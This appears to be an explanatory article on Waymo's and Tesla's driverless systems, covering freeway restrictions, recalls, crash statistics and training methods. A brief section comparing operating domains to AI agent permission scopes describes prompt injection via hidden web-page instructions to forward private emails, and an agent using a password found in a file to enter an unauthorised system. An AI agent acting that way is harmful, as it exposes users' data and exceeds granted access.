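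A permit allows a company to serve an area but does not require it to. When the DMV widened Waymo's territory in November 2025, the company gave a timetable for San Diego but not for most of the other new areas, according to CBS News. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) noted that Waymo has recently added Torrance, Manhattan Beach and El Segundo to its service in Los Angeles, where it now has more than 1,000 cars. Most of Waymo's growth within cities has come from additions like these, which are small compared with starting service in a city.

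### What remote staff can and cannot do

Even inside the domain, the software sometimes can't choose between two readings of a scene and requests help from remote assistance staff. They can answer its questions or propose a path around an obstacle, though the software can reject the path if its sensors show something in the way. Because the staff don't watch every car for errors, they may never learn of a mistake the software makes with confidence.

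In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty around the world at any one time. With a fleet of about 3,000 cars, each person covered about 40. This ratio works only if most cars need no help most of the time and requests for help are spread out over time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but in some cases it also sent staff requests to confirm what it had detected. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day, but so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind. Some cars waited in or near junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended the service.

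If each request takes half a minute to answer, 70 people can clear 140 requests a minute, which is ample on an ordinary day. But if 700 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes, and a car that waits that long in a junction may cause the next car to need help too. Hiring more people would shorten the queue, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Waymo chose instead to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations.

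The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026 was worse for passengers, but it happened because Baidu's own systems failed. In San Francisco, both the cars and the staff were working. California's April rules have since set standards for remote staff. When the commission asked Waymo about disruptions, the company described incident teams, limits on operations and messages to riders.

Remote help is least useful at high speed. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, told the Arizona radio station KJZZ that the delay in the connection becomes a big problem on a highway at 70 mph (*Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why*, 2026). At that speed a car covers about 31 metres every second. Even with a perfect connection, it would travel more than 300 metres while a remote helper took ten seconds to understand the images and reply, unless it slowed down.

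### Freeways, from opening to ban

Freeways are in some ways easier than city streets because they have no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic. But mistakes happen at higher speed, and stopping, the standard response to uncertainty, can cause a crash when the cars behind are doing 70 mph. Waymo carried passengers on city streets for five years before it offered them freeway trips. The trips began on 12 November 2025 in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, at all hours, with priority for riders who had signed up to try new features (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). Waymo later added Miami and Austin, bringing the number of markets with freeway trips to five (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

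The first recorded problems came the following spring in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company then took its cars off freeways altogether.

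In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade described riding through a construction zone with his fiancée that month. He saw signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. The minimal risk rule is meant to make a car stop when something is wrong, but in Slade's account the car never stopped for that reason.

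The errors also came in clusters, involving five cars on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Human drivers make mistakes separately, and a driver who sees another car among the cones may take it as a warning. Cars running the same software that reach the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so one weakness can put several vehicles in front of a road crew in one night.

In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns the cars and updated their software remotely between 16 and 29 June. The update improved how the cars detect construction zones, prioritized those zones over other freeway hazards, and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

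Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, according to the recall report. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that public freeway rides did not return until late July. Waymo presumably spent the month between running freeway trips without public riders, repeating the steps it takes in a new city.

The fix lasted a little over three months. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

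The DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November, and the change became public six days later. The agency said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said this had happened "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May incidents. The order bars driverless rides and tests on the state's freeways. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

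The order covers only California, but Waymo extended the halt to its other markets. Freeway driving in all of Waymo's markets is therefore back at the second step of opening a city, with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo has pointed out that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and its service on surface streets continues. On this view, limiting where the cars may drive worked as intended, because the company and the regulator could exclude the road type that caused trouble and leave the rest of the service running. That is an advantage over a product that claims to work everywhere. But each restriction came only after the cars had driven into places where people were working. Waymo had also judged its June repair good enough for the cars to carry the public, and the November incidents are evidence against that judgement.

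The repairs may have been too specific to the incidents that prompted them. Waymo worked on its response to closures in April, but in May its cars drove between cones. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. In November the police were holding back traffic on a freeway, which may not have looked like a construction zone. This kind of repair often fails on the long tail of rare situations, because each fix covers a case that has already happened.

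Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which an officer had been briefly hidden from the car. Hawkins said on 23 November that Waymo had already sent out software for the freeway problems. But Reuters reported on 20 November, in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, that only the hand-signal update was complete and that Waymo was still working on the closed lanes. The Reuters account is more likely to be right because it rests on Waymo's own statement.

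The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which makes the fleet about three times as large as it was in May 2025.

### Permission scopes as a domain for software

The nearest software equivalent of an operational design domain is a permission scope, the list of things an agent may read, change or run. A company might let a coding agent edit the files in one project folder and run the tests, but not access the customer database or publish a new version. Many tools pause and ask a person to approve anything outside the list, much as a Waymo car refers a question to remote staff. If no answer comes, the agent can stop with its work saved, which is usually safer than a car stopping in a freeway lane.

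The software boundary is stronger in one respect, because an operating system can block access to a file whatever the agent tries, even if the agent doesn't recognise that the file is off limits. Waymo's cars could stay out of a closed lane only by recognising that it was closed.

The boundary is harder to set for an AI that runs commands on a computer, though. Engineers can drive every street inside a geofence before opening the service. Permission to run commands covers more actions than anyone can test in advance, including deleting a folder, installing a program and contacting another machine. Each user's computer also holds different files and programs, so tests on one are weaker evidence about the next than a month of driving in Phoenix is about the following month there.

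Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose an AI agent may read a person's email, read web pages and send messages. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page telling the agent to forward private emails, and an agent that followed them would not have exceeded any single permission. An agent's access can even grow during a task. If a file in the project folder contains the password to another system, the agent could use it to enter a system its owner never meant it to reach. A robotaxi's permitted zones don't combine in this way, and it can't gain access to a new city during a trip.

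Narrow scopes also make agents less useful. People use agents because the work varies, and an agent that asks for approval every minute saves little time, so users tend to widen the scope or approve requests without reading them. Robotaxi operators have less of this problem because passengers can't widen the geofence.

Finally, the same action can be safe or harmful depending on the state of the system, just as a lane can be open on Monday and full of workers on Tuesday. Deleting every record in a test copy of a database does no damage, but the same command on the live database might erase a company's orders. A scope that only allows or forbids the command applies equally to both. Careful companies therefore keep the copy and the live system on separate machines with separate passwords, and give the agent only the password to the copy.

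## Waymo's safety record and the rare situations it gets wrong

Confining cars to familiar streets makes them easier to test, but fatal crashes are still too rare to give a reliable death rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show with confidence that it killed no more people than human drivers do.

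### How many miles a proof takes

At the time, Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet exactly that dangerous could still cover 100 million miles without a death by chance. If deaths happen independently, the chance of no deaths is e^(−m), where m is the average number of deaths over the distance. That chance falls to about 5% when m reaches 3, which takes 275 million miles, the distance given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an Engineering.com article about the RAND work. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than average. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to do it.

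Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. Over that distance, drivers with the average death rate would cause about 2.4 deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have a 9% chance, or e^(−2.4), of causing none by luck.

Each death raises the number of miles a fleet needs to show that it is no worse than average. On the same assumptions, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 580 million. Finer comparisons require even more, and Kalra and Paddock put the upper end of their range at hundreds of billions of miles.

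"Driving to Safety" concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That was correct, since Waymo reached hundreds of millions of miles only by running a public service. Before a release, the company relies partly on simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo ran the study itself, and it covers only crashes that people have already had, so it can't reveal a kind of crash that only software would cause.

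### Two deaths and the question of fault

Through June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had been in two publicly documented fatal crashes. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo.

On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed a 27-year-old man. One of those vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to the *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* from Humanoid Liability, a small legal site. Police arrested the Tesla's driver.

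On 14 September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit its rear left corner, and the rider fell into the road, where a car in the next lane struck him. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), relaying local reports, says that the car's driver fled and that the Waymo was empty. This account of the first impact comes from Waymo's own report to NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces.

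Waymo has a clean record on deaths if those caused by other people don't count. A fair comparison must also exclude such deaths from the human rate, which lowers that rate and increases the distance Waymo must drive to show it is safer. If the exclusion halved the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance needed would double to 550 million miles.

The alternative is to count every fatal crash a vehicle is involved in, whoever caused it, for both Waymo and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gives a human figure. Drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin had 4,895 fatal-crash involvements in 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about double RAND's rate, partly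 because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, enough for about six involvements at the human rate. The chance of two or fewer at that rate is about 6%. The record on deaths therefore favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would weaken it considerably. The comparison is also rough because the human figure covers whole metropolitan areas from 2021 to 2024.

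### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to settle the question much sooner. Waymo (2026) reported that over the 220 million miles to March, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. A September update, which included miles to June, reported 95% fewer serious crashes and no change in the other two figures.

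The table uses the March figures and RAND's death rate. Waymo's injury and airbag counts follow from its published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Human drivers, over 220 million miles | Waymo | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.91 | 863 | 156 | Under 1 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.68 | 371 | 66 | 1.8 million |
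| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 50 | 3 | 13 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 2.4 | 2 | 275 million |

Chance can't plausibly explain why Waymo had 156 injury crashes instead of the expected 863, or three serious ones instead of 50. But it could easily explain two deaths instead of 2.4. Waymo accepts this and doesn't yet report deaths as a separate category. The June figures also imply three crashes with serious injury or death, so the number didn't rise in the 50 million miles between the two editions, although Waymo doesn't count a case until it has the police report. The two fatal crashes are presumably among the three.

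Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it then weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting has a large effect. In the March figures, the human rate for injury crashes is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix.

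Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Police reports for 2022 covered about 5.9 million crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles driven, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's record includes every crash that involves one of its vehicles, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make a fleet of average drivers look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

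Waymo also adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust its figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably understates its advantage there.

The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the human benchmarks and two comparisons based on them, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The later totals use the same methods but are updates to a company web page. Quartz (2026) wrote that the research behind the 220-million-mile figures had been peer reviewed, which is true of the methods but not of the totals. Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage, so other researchers can repeat the calculation, though they have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

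### What independent researchers found

The IIHS study is the most useful outside check because it used a different method. Companies must report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while people often report nothing, so Teoh and colleagues read the reports one by one. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They counted 159 such crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

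Those 64 crashes came in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only a handful of crashes. For injury crashes the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

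The two estimates agree partly by coincidence. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of the rate Waymo uses. They compared Waymo with the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. But they also left out minor Waymo injuries that people would not normally report, so both methods find large reductions. The estimated number of injuries prevented still depends heavily on the method. Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in September and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. With the IIHS rates from Teoh and colleagues, the same mileage would give roughly 330 fewer injury crashes.

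Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Journalists who read the reports reached a similar view. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed the 45 most serious crashes in one batch, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a front wheel that came off in Austin. Its later review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Both reviews rely mainly on narratives written by Waymo, which has little reason to emphasize its own car's part in a crash.

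Critics point out that many Waymos carry nobody, so there are fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 cars, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, against 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain the result, but it doesn't account for the extra miles driven without passengers. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven without a passenger, and if that were true everywhere, an 82% reduction per mile would be about 64% per mile of passenger travel. Human taxis drive empty too, so the fair figure is between the two.

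Another objection is that the average driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate.

Rear-end collisions account for about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. A car that brakes when a human would not could cause a rear-end collision without being legally at fault. In the IIHS data, however, other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, although the sample is too small to rule out that the rates are the same.

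The results also apply only to the places and software they came from. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) limits its conclusion to Waymo at its present scale, since no other operator publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's total combines years of different software versions, so a new release could be worse than the old ones and the difference would take months to show up in the average.

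### Why rare events outlast testing

A self-driving system can have a low crash rate and still mishandle many rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a parade crossing a junction, and each occurs once in 10 million miles on average. Together they would occur about once every 10,000 miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet about one a year, and almost never the same kind twice. Waymo's fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so it would meet about 390 a week.

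Suppose engineers test for 10 million miles and perfectly fix every kind of event they see. They would still miss about 370 of the 1,000 kinds, because an event that happens once in 10 million miles on average has a 37% chance of not happening in any particular 10 million. Together, the missed kinds would occur about once every 27,000 miles. After 30 million miles of testing, about 50 kinds would remain, and the fleet would encounter one of them about 20 times a week.

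That version understates the engineers' problem, because real events are not all equally rare. Suppose there are another 10,000 kinds of event that each occur once in a billion miles. Together they would occur once every 100,000 miles, but 30 million miles of testing would reveal only about 300 of the kinds. Once engineers have dealt with the more common events, nearly all the remaining ones are this rare. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run AI at Tesla, makes a related claim, the "march of nines", that each extra nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before.

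Most odd events don't end in a crash, because a car that brakes for anything in its path can handle a mattress it has never seen. This caution fails when the software doesn't detect anything unusual, or when the right response depends on a rule rather than on avoiding contact.

### Buses, gates and floodwater

Waymo has issued recalls for several failures of this sort. A recall of driverless software is usually an update the company sends to its cars, often before filing the paperwork, so the number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how serious the fault was.

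In December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, because the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. The company updated the software and in February 2024 issued its first recall.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles after its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times, without injuring anyone. A thin chain across a driveway gives the sensors little to detect, and the road behind it looks open. Waymo had already sent out improved software by the end of 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025.

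Waymo first responded to flooded roads by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps. These changes reduce how often its cars encounter deep water but don't make the software better at recognising it. A car could still drive into deep water on a street that floods in weather the limits allow.

The school-bus failures lasted longest. When a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, American drivers must stop, usually in both directions, and wait until the signals end. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta broke this rule, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the cars might slow or stop for the bus and then drive on. This suggests that the software recognised the bus but not how long the car had to wait.

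The school district in Austin had cameras on its buses and sent the regulator a list of 19 violations in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo updated the software again on 17 November and said that it now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

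In early December the district offered Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who ran the district's buses, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). By 23 January 2026 the district had counted 23 violations, including some after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, had opened its own inquiry (Education Week, 2026).

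The test may not have helped because a car park lacks most of what makes a school bus difficult on a real street, such as a queue of traffic, a bus half hidden by a van or a child who is slow to cross. The engineers could check that the cars recognised seven kinds of bus, but they could not test combinations of these difficulties.

### Safer on average, with unfamiliar mistakes

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes comes from different situations than these failures. Over the 271 million miles to June, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had two injury crashes involving a single vehicle, compared with an expected 72. Alcohol, speeding and distraction contribute to many such crashes, and software can't be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone.

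Human drivers fail mostly by not paying attention or by taking risks, so other people can often guess where the danger is and, for example, keep away from a weaving car. A Waymo that has stopped for a school bus appears to be driving safely, and a child could reasonably step out in front of it. Some people pass stopped buses illegally, but few stop properly first and then drive on while the lights are still flashing.

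Driverless taxis also create risks of their own. Three of the 45 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed happened when a passenger opened a door into someone's path. A human driver might have seen the person coming and told the passenger to wait.

The crash figures miss much of this. They don't include a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that delays an ambulance, as a Waymo did for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today (2026). Even a death would barely change them. If a Waymo had killed a child beside one of those buses, the count of serious crashes to June would have been four instead of three, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The public would have reacted far more strongly than that change suggests, as Cruise discovered after a single crash in 2023.

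Waymo's average safety record is good evidence that replacing human drivers with its cars on city streets prevents injuries, but we can learn little from it about a particular street at a particular hour. Austin's school district wanted the cars off the roads around schools while children were arriving and leaving, a few hours a day, until the software worked. Waymo would have lost some rides and very little of its safety benefit, and the limit would have protected the children even if the next update failed too.

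## Tesla and Waymo: two ways to build a driving system

Waymo's crash record comes from cars that use laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and a separate program that checks each planned move before the car makes it. Tesla is trying to automate driving with cameras and a single neural network, a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. Tesla's cars would be cheaper to build, and if the network can handle streets that weren't in its training data, they would also spread to new places much faster.

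### A cyclist and a double-parked van

Imagine a car travelling at 25 mph on a two-way street. A delivery van has double-parked 30 metres ahead, and a cyclist just behind the van is about to swing out around it. The car will reach the van in under three seconds.

A modular system deals with this in stages. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects: a stationary van and a cyclist doing 10 mph. Prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, and might give the cyclist an 80% chance of moving out and a 20% chance of stopping. Planning uses those estimates to choose a path, in this case by slowing down and following the cyclist past the van. Control converts the path into steering and braking.

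Perception can miss the cyclist if the van hides half of her. Prediction can wrongly forecast that she will stop. Planning can mistake the van for traffic waiting at a light and queue behind it indefinitely, and control can brake too gently for a wet road. Information also gets lost between stages. A perception stage designed to output only an object's type, position and speed can't pass on that the cyclist has just glanced over her shoulder, which a human driver would take as a sign that she is about to pull out.

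The car logs each stage's output, so an engineer can look for the earliest one that was wrong. If perception listed the cyclist correctly but the next stage wrongly predicted that she would stop, the fault is in prediction. A repair can still cause problems in another stage, because engineers tune each stage to the errors of the one before it. Suppose they had adjusted the planner to ignore very brief detections because perception used to report objects that weren't there. The planner might then ignore a real cyclist who appears suddenly.

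An end-to-end system turns camera video into a path, with no engineer-defined list of objects in between. The glance over the shoulder can affect the steering if it helped to predict what human drivers did in the training videos, without anyone writing a rule about double-parked vans. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy told a conference that Tesla had liked its old modular design because it was "so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives a typical example of these value judgments, the choice between driving through a large puddle and moving briefly into an empty oncoming lane. People make this choice without a rule, and a network can learn to choose roughly as they do.

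When this system gets the cyclist wrong, the engineer has the video and the bad path, but no intermediate stage to examine. She can erase the cyclist from the clip and see whether the path changes, or train a second network to read out what the first one detected. Neither method shows for certain why the car turned. The usual fix is to add similar clips and retrain, but this can change how the car drives in other situations, so she has to test all of its driving again.

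The network also learns people's bad habits, such as passing cyclists too closely. NHTSA is looking into reports that Tesla's vehicles exceeded speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. Nobody outside Tesla knows the cause, but many human drivers also speed near schools.

### Why copying drivers drifts

Even a network that copies good drivers well may recover poorly from its own mistakes, because good drivers rarely get into trouble and recordings of them contain few examples of getting out of it. If the network steers slightly too far left, its cameras record a view that is rare in its training videos. It is then more likely to make another mistake, and the mistakes can carry the car further from the situations in those videos.

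In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a trip involves T decisions, and the copy gets a fraction ε of them wrong in the situations a human driver would get into. In the worst case, the car gets every decision after its first mistake wrong. It has T chances to make that mistake, and each could lead to up to T wrong decisions, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most T²ε.

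If a system makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong, then over a minute T is 600 and ε is 0.00001, so the bound is 600 × 600 × 0.00001, or 3.6 wrong decisions. Only about 0.6% of such minutes would contain a mistake, but one mistake could lead to hundreds more.

A year later, with their colleague Geoffrey Gordon, they published a remedy. The copy drives, a human states what they would have done in each situation it got into, and the engineers retrain it on those answers and repeat the process. Because the training now covers the situations that the copy's own mistakes lead to, the bound falls to Tε, or 0.006 in this example. Doubling the length of the trip doubles this bound, whereas it quadruples the earlier one.

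Both figures are worst cases, and real cars recover from most small errors. The 0.006 also depends on the assumptions that the error rate stays just as low in situations the copy's own driving creates, and that a human could correct any single mistake almost at once. The second assumption is reasonable for a car that has drifted slightly off centre, but not for one that has already pulled out in front of the cyclist, because no later correction would help.

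Developers collect examples of how to correct driving mistakes in several ways. In 2016 Nvidia's engineers mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the main one and paired their off-centre images with the steering that would bring the car back to the centre. Tesla owners can provide corrections when they take over from the supervised system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a program called the Critic flags poor driving on the company's driverless trips, engineers generate better alternatives and train the software on them, and the revised software must pass simulated tests before release.

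### Tests on recordings and tests in simulation

Drift also makes the cheapest way to test a driving system less reliable. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the software a recorded trip and compare its choices with the human driver's. If the software steers ten centimetres too far left, the next frame still shows the road from the human's position, so the errors never add up. A cyclist also keeps to her recorded path, even if the software chooses to cut her off.

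A system can score well on such tests with almost no information about the road. In 2023 Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues gave a small network only the car's own recent movements, with no camera or laser data. It predicted the human driver's path about as accurately as the leading end-to-end systems on a widely used open-loop benchmark, mainly because most drivers usually keep moving as they were.

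In a closed-loop test, the software's choices change what happens next. If the car swerves, its view changes and the simulated traffic reacts. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares open-loop testing to "stepping into a video replay" and puts the company's simulated driving at tens of billions of miles. Waymo (2026) also introduced a model that generates camera and laser images, so engineers can start from a real trip and add, for example, a car coming the wrong way. Closed-loop tests are limited by how realistically the simulated people behave. If no simulated cyclist ever wobbles, the tests won't show how the car responds to a real cyclist who does.

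### The designs in 2026

Tesla describes its system as one network that turns camera input into driving, without radar, laser scanners (lidar) or high-definition maps, according to CEO Interviews, an index of executives' public statements. The Cybercab has eight cameras. In a post that the blogger qwagrox quotes in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy argues that no one can define a clean boundary between perception, prediction and planning. If engineers train everything together, they can use an error in the final path to correct every earlier step.

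Waymo has moved a long way in the same direction. Its early software used separate small models for tasks such as finding pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Its cars now run a large learned model with three main components. A fast one combines cameras, lidar and radar to locate each object precisely. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Engineers train the components together, so the system is end-to-end even though it has separate modules. The trade press calls this "modular" end-to-end, as opposed to "monolithic", as Yoshida explains in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*.

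Waymo then adds a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends would also protect its lead. This layer can keep a car out of a closed lane only if some part of the system has recognised that the lane is closed, which Waymo's cars failed to do on California's freeways.

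Other developers fall between Tesla and Waymo. The British start-up Wayve trains one network for the whole task and uses no high-definition maps, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, keeps separate modules and has rebuilt some with end-to-end training, according to a forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025). Nvidia sells carmakers an end-to-end network with a conventional safety program running alongside it. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and Wayve play down the separate parts of their systems because investors prefer the simpler story. That seems plausible, and it would mean the sensors now differ more than the software.

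A camera records direction and colour but not distance, which the software must infer from size, movement and overlapping views. Lidar measures distance directly by timing laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain and fog. Thirumalai said that when Waymo trained models without one or more types of sensor, their perception was much worse. Musk has argued that extra sensors make cars less safe because the software must choose between conflicting readings. In July Elluswamy said that Tesla's unsupervised record of 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" supported using cameras alone (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human injury rate that Waymo uses, average drivers would have about 1.5 injury crashes over that distance and roughly a one-in-five chance of none, so the record was too short to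 support his claim.

### What more data buys

Tesla and Wayve expect their approach to win because of the Bitter Lesson, Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power and data eventually beat designs that rely on human expertise. Some published results support this view. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel, Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo trained models of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving. Errors fell steadily as computing power rose, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. As computing power grew, it was best to increase the size of the model 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. Zheng, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with about 30,000 hours of human driving. They also found that adding a few examples of a rare situation greatly improved performance in it.

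In both studies performance followed a power law, so each doubling of the input cuts errors by about the same percentage. If a doubling of data cut errors by 10%, eliminating 90% of errors would take about 22 doublings, or four million times as much data. The true percentage may be higher, and well-chosen examples reduce errors more than average ones do. Even so, a power law is less encouraging than Karpathy's march of nines, because each extra nine takes a constant multiple of the effort spent on the previous one instead of the same amount.

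### Miles, crash reports and new cities

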